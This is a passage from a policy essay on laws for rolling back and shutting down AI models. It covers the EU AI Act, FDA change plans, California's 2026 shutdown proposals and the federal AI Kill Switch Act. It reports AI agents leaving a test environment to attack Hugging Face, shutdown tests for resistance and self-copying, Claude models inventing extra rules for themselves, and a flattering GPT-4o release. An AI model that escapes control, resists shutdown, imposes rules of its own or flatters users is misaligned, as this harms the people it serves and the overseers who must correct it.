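The plan can also set rules for release. For example, the company might give the new version to five hospitals for a month and return them to the old one if radiologists report too many missed cases. The law doesn't require release rules in every plan, but the FDA can make a plan include performance requirements and a duty to notify people if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

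The EU's AI Act similarly requires the provider's instructions to list changes that the provider had already planned when the system was first assessed, and these changes don't count as substantial modifications. Planning changes in advance works well for a program with one task and a known right answer. It would be much harder for a general chatbot, because no one can list every acceptable change to a system that answers questions about medicine, law and cooking. A chatbot's operator could still set limits for a few dangerous subjects before changing anything, and have someone outside the company check them.

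### From SB 1047 to the California report

California's legislature first tried to require an emergency shutdown capability in 2024, with SB 1047. Before training a large model, developers would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". They would also have needed outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*, he called it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public. The R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction* quotes his complaint that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of large systems.

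In an order of 18 September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Newsom gave state agencies and outside experts two months to recommend changes to the law. He wanted advice on several measures he had rejected. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), the order covered auditors based inside AI companies, outside checks of the companies' safety documents, a regularly tested kill switch, and a wider definition of the incidents companies must report.

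The agencies' report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it two days later. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that state officials could order a model shut down if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, and the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened.

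Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes a California plan under which the developer would remain responsible for acting first, and the state would step in only if the company could not or would not contain the danger. Companies would have to work with cloud providers to prepare procedures for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent organisations would test these procedures regularly, partly to check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. According to the article, models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable.

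These tests may be more useful than the power to give orders. A shutdown order does little good if the company's engineers discover only after receiving it that their emergency tool doesn't reach half the servers. An untested tool can also make things worse, as Cloudflare's kill switch did in December 2025.

The report also recommends independent tests throughout development and limits on using AI to design more powerful AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents. In CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, says auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that hire them. The report therefore suggests the state might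 choose the auditor.

None of these proposals is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reports and shutdown powers. The proposals deal only with catastrophes. CalMatters points out that the report doesn't discuss discrimination or harm to children's mental health, so another release like the flattering GPT-4o would probably fall outside the emergency power.

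### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act is a federal bill, not yet law, that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Slaughter and May mistakenly count it among the bills before state legislatures.

Lieu's printed draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from ten days earlier, covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing. They would have to be able to stop a model from answering, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, cut off all users, and shut the system down. They would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days. Such incidents include a loss of control, interference with a shutdown, and unintended behaviour that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

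Under the draft, the Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. It would have to consider requiring a graduated set of milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability, or moving customers to a backup or "an earlier version". The department could still leave rollback out of the rules.

After a covered incident, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to take measures proportionate to the danger. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and monitoring data, warn users and confirm that it had obeyed, and the department would check. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

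The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would then have five days to answer. If no answer came, the request would fail. The request would not suspend the order, so the model could be off for a week before the department replied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

### Should a government be able to switch off a model?

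A supporter quoted by the office of Rep. Lieu argues that no law now guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can shut them down. This is a good argument for requiring companies to have that ability, which would be useful whoever decided to use it. The case for a government order is that a company has commercial reasons to keep a dangerous model running, while the harm may fall on people who never used it. If the company's managers hesitate for a week during a serious attack, somebody else needs the authority to order a shutdown.

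In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, on the legal site Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who orders a shutdown, what it switches off and when it is justified. The two proposals answer these questions differently, and neither answers all of them well.

The federal draft gives the decision to one cabinet member, who must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but doesn't need their agreement. That cabinet member then decides whether the order was a mistake. A court can review it later, and Congress gets a report. In California, a judge could suspend a mistaken order sooner, but state officials could end up switching off a service worldwide because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there.

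From a civil-liberties point of view, the threat of an order is more dangerous than a mistaken order. Millions of people use chatbots to read, write and ask questions about politics. An official who can switch off a chatbot can also threaten to do it, and a company might quietly change its chatbot's answers about the government to avoid an order, leaving a court with no order to review. The federal draft makes this harder to detect because it exempts what companies submit to the department from freedom-of-information laws. A fair version of the law would require officials to publish every order with its reasons, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

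An order to "shut down such technology" could apply to one model, a product or everything a company has built on the same weights. A narrower order is usually better. If the danger comes from an agent that sends emails, disabling its email tool may be enough, and a user asking about ibuprofen can keep using the system. California's rule on the least restrictive measure would require officials to consider such narrower options. The federal requirement of proportionate action also favors them, but is looser.

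The hardest question is what evidence an order should require. The federal draft requires that an incident has occurred, which protects companies from orders based on speculation but may mean an order comes too late to prevent deaths. California could act before any harm, but officials would have to rely on a prediction.

Suppose officials receive 1,000 alarming reports, of which 20 describe a real emergency. If officials recognise 90% of the real ones and wrongly order a shutdown in 5% of the others, they will issue 18 justified orders and 49 mistaken ones. Nearly three-quarters of the shutdowns would be errors, even though the officials judged most reports correctly. This is a strong reason to start with a measure that does little harm if the report is wrong, such as slowing the model down or suspending a few accounts while experts check the report.

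The federal draft's definition of a loss of control makes errors more likely. It includes any system that pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for instance by changing its own "operational rules" without permission. Read literally, this could cover the Claude models that made up extra rules for themselves during long tasks, which was annoying but not an emergency. The draft also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in a test when they attacked Hugging Face, so a company could argue that even this attack wasn't covered. A court might disagree because the agents had left the controlled environment, but it would be better to settle this before an emergency.

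On balance, the case for a tested ability to shut a model down is much stronger than the case for these powers to order a shutdown. The order against Fable 5 showed that officials can already force a shutdown under export-control law. A dedicated law with a clear threshold, quick review by a judge and published reasons could therefore restrain the government as well as the companies, provided that it replaced such improvised orders instead of adding another power.

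### Which tools the law requires

| Rule | Status in November 2026 | Limited release | Reversal or shutdown | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not required | A way to stop the system; correction, withdrawal, disabling or recall if it breaks the rules | Logs for at least six months; incident reports |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force | The Commission can restrict availability | The Commission can require withdrawal or recall | Documentation; incident reports for the most capable models |
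| California's SB 53 | In force | Not required | Not required | Published safety plans; incident reports |
| NIST's framework | Voluntary | No set stages | Ways to replace or deactivate a system | Tracking of incidents and changes |
| FDA change control plans | In force; companies choose whether to use them | Only if the approved plan includes it | Only if the approved plan includes it | The plan and test results |
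| California's November report | Proposal | Not proposed for ordinary updates | Tested shutdown procedures; state orders | Incident reports within 48 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House | Not required | Ability to shut down; regulators must consider a return to an earlier version | Incident reports within 15 days; preserved weights and data after an order |

Records are the most common requirement, probably because they are the easiest to write into law. A legislator can require six months of logs without knowing anything about a product. But a fixed rule for canary releases, such as "1% for two days", would be too strict for some changes and useless for others.

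A rule about reversal would be easier to write. A law could require the operator of a large chatbot to be able to return to a recently tested configuration within, say, an hour, and to demonstrate this in a yearly drill with an auditor present. None of the rules in the table requires this. Most of their shutdown provisions would leave users with no model at all, which is often worse for them than using the previous week's version.
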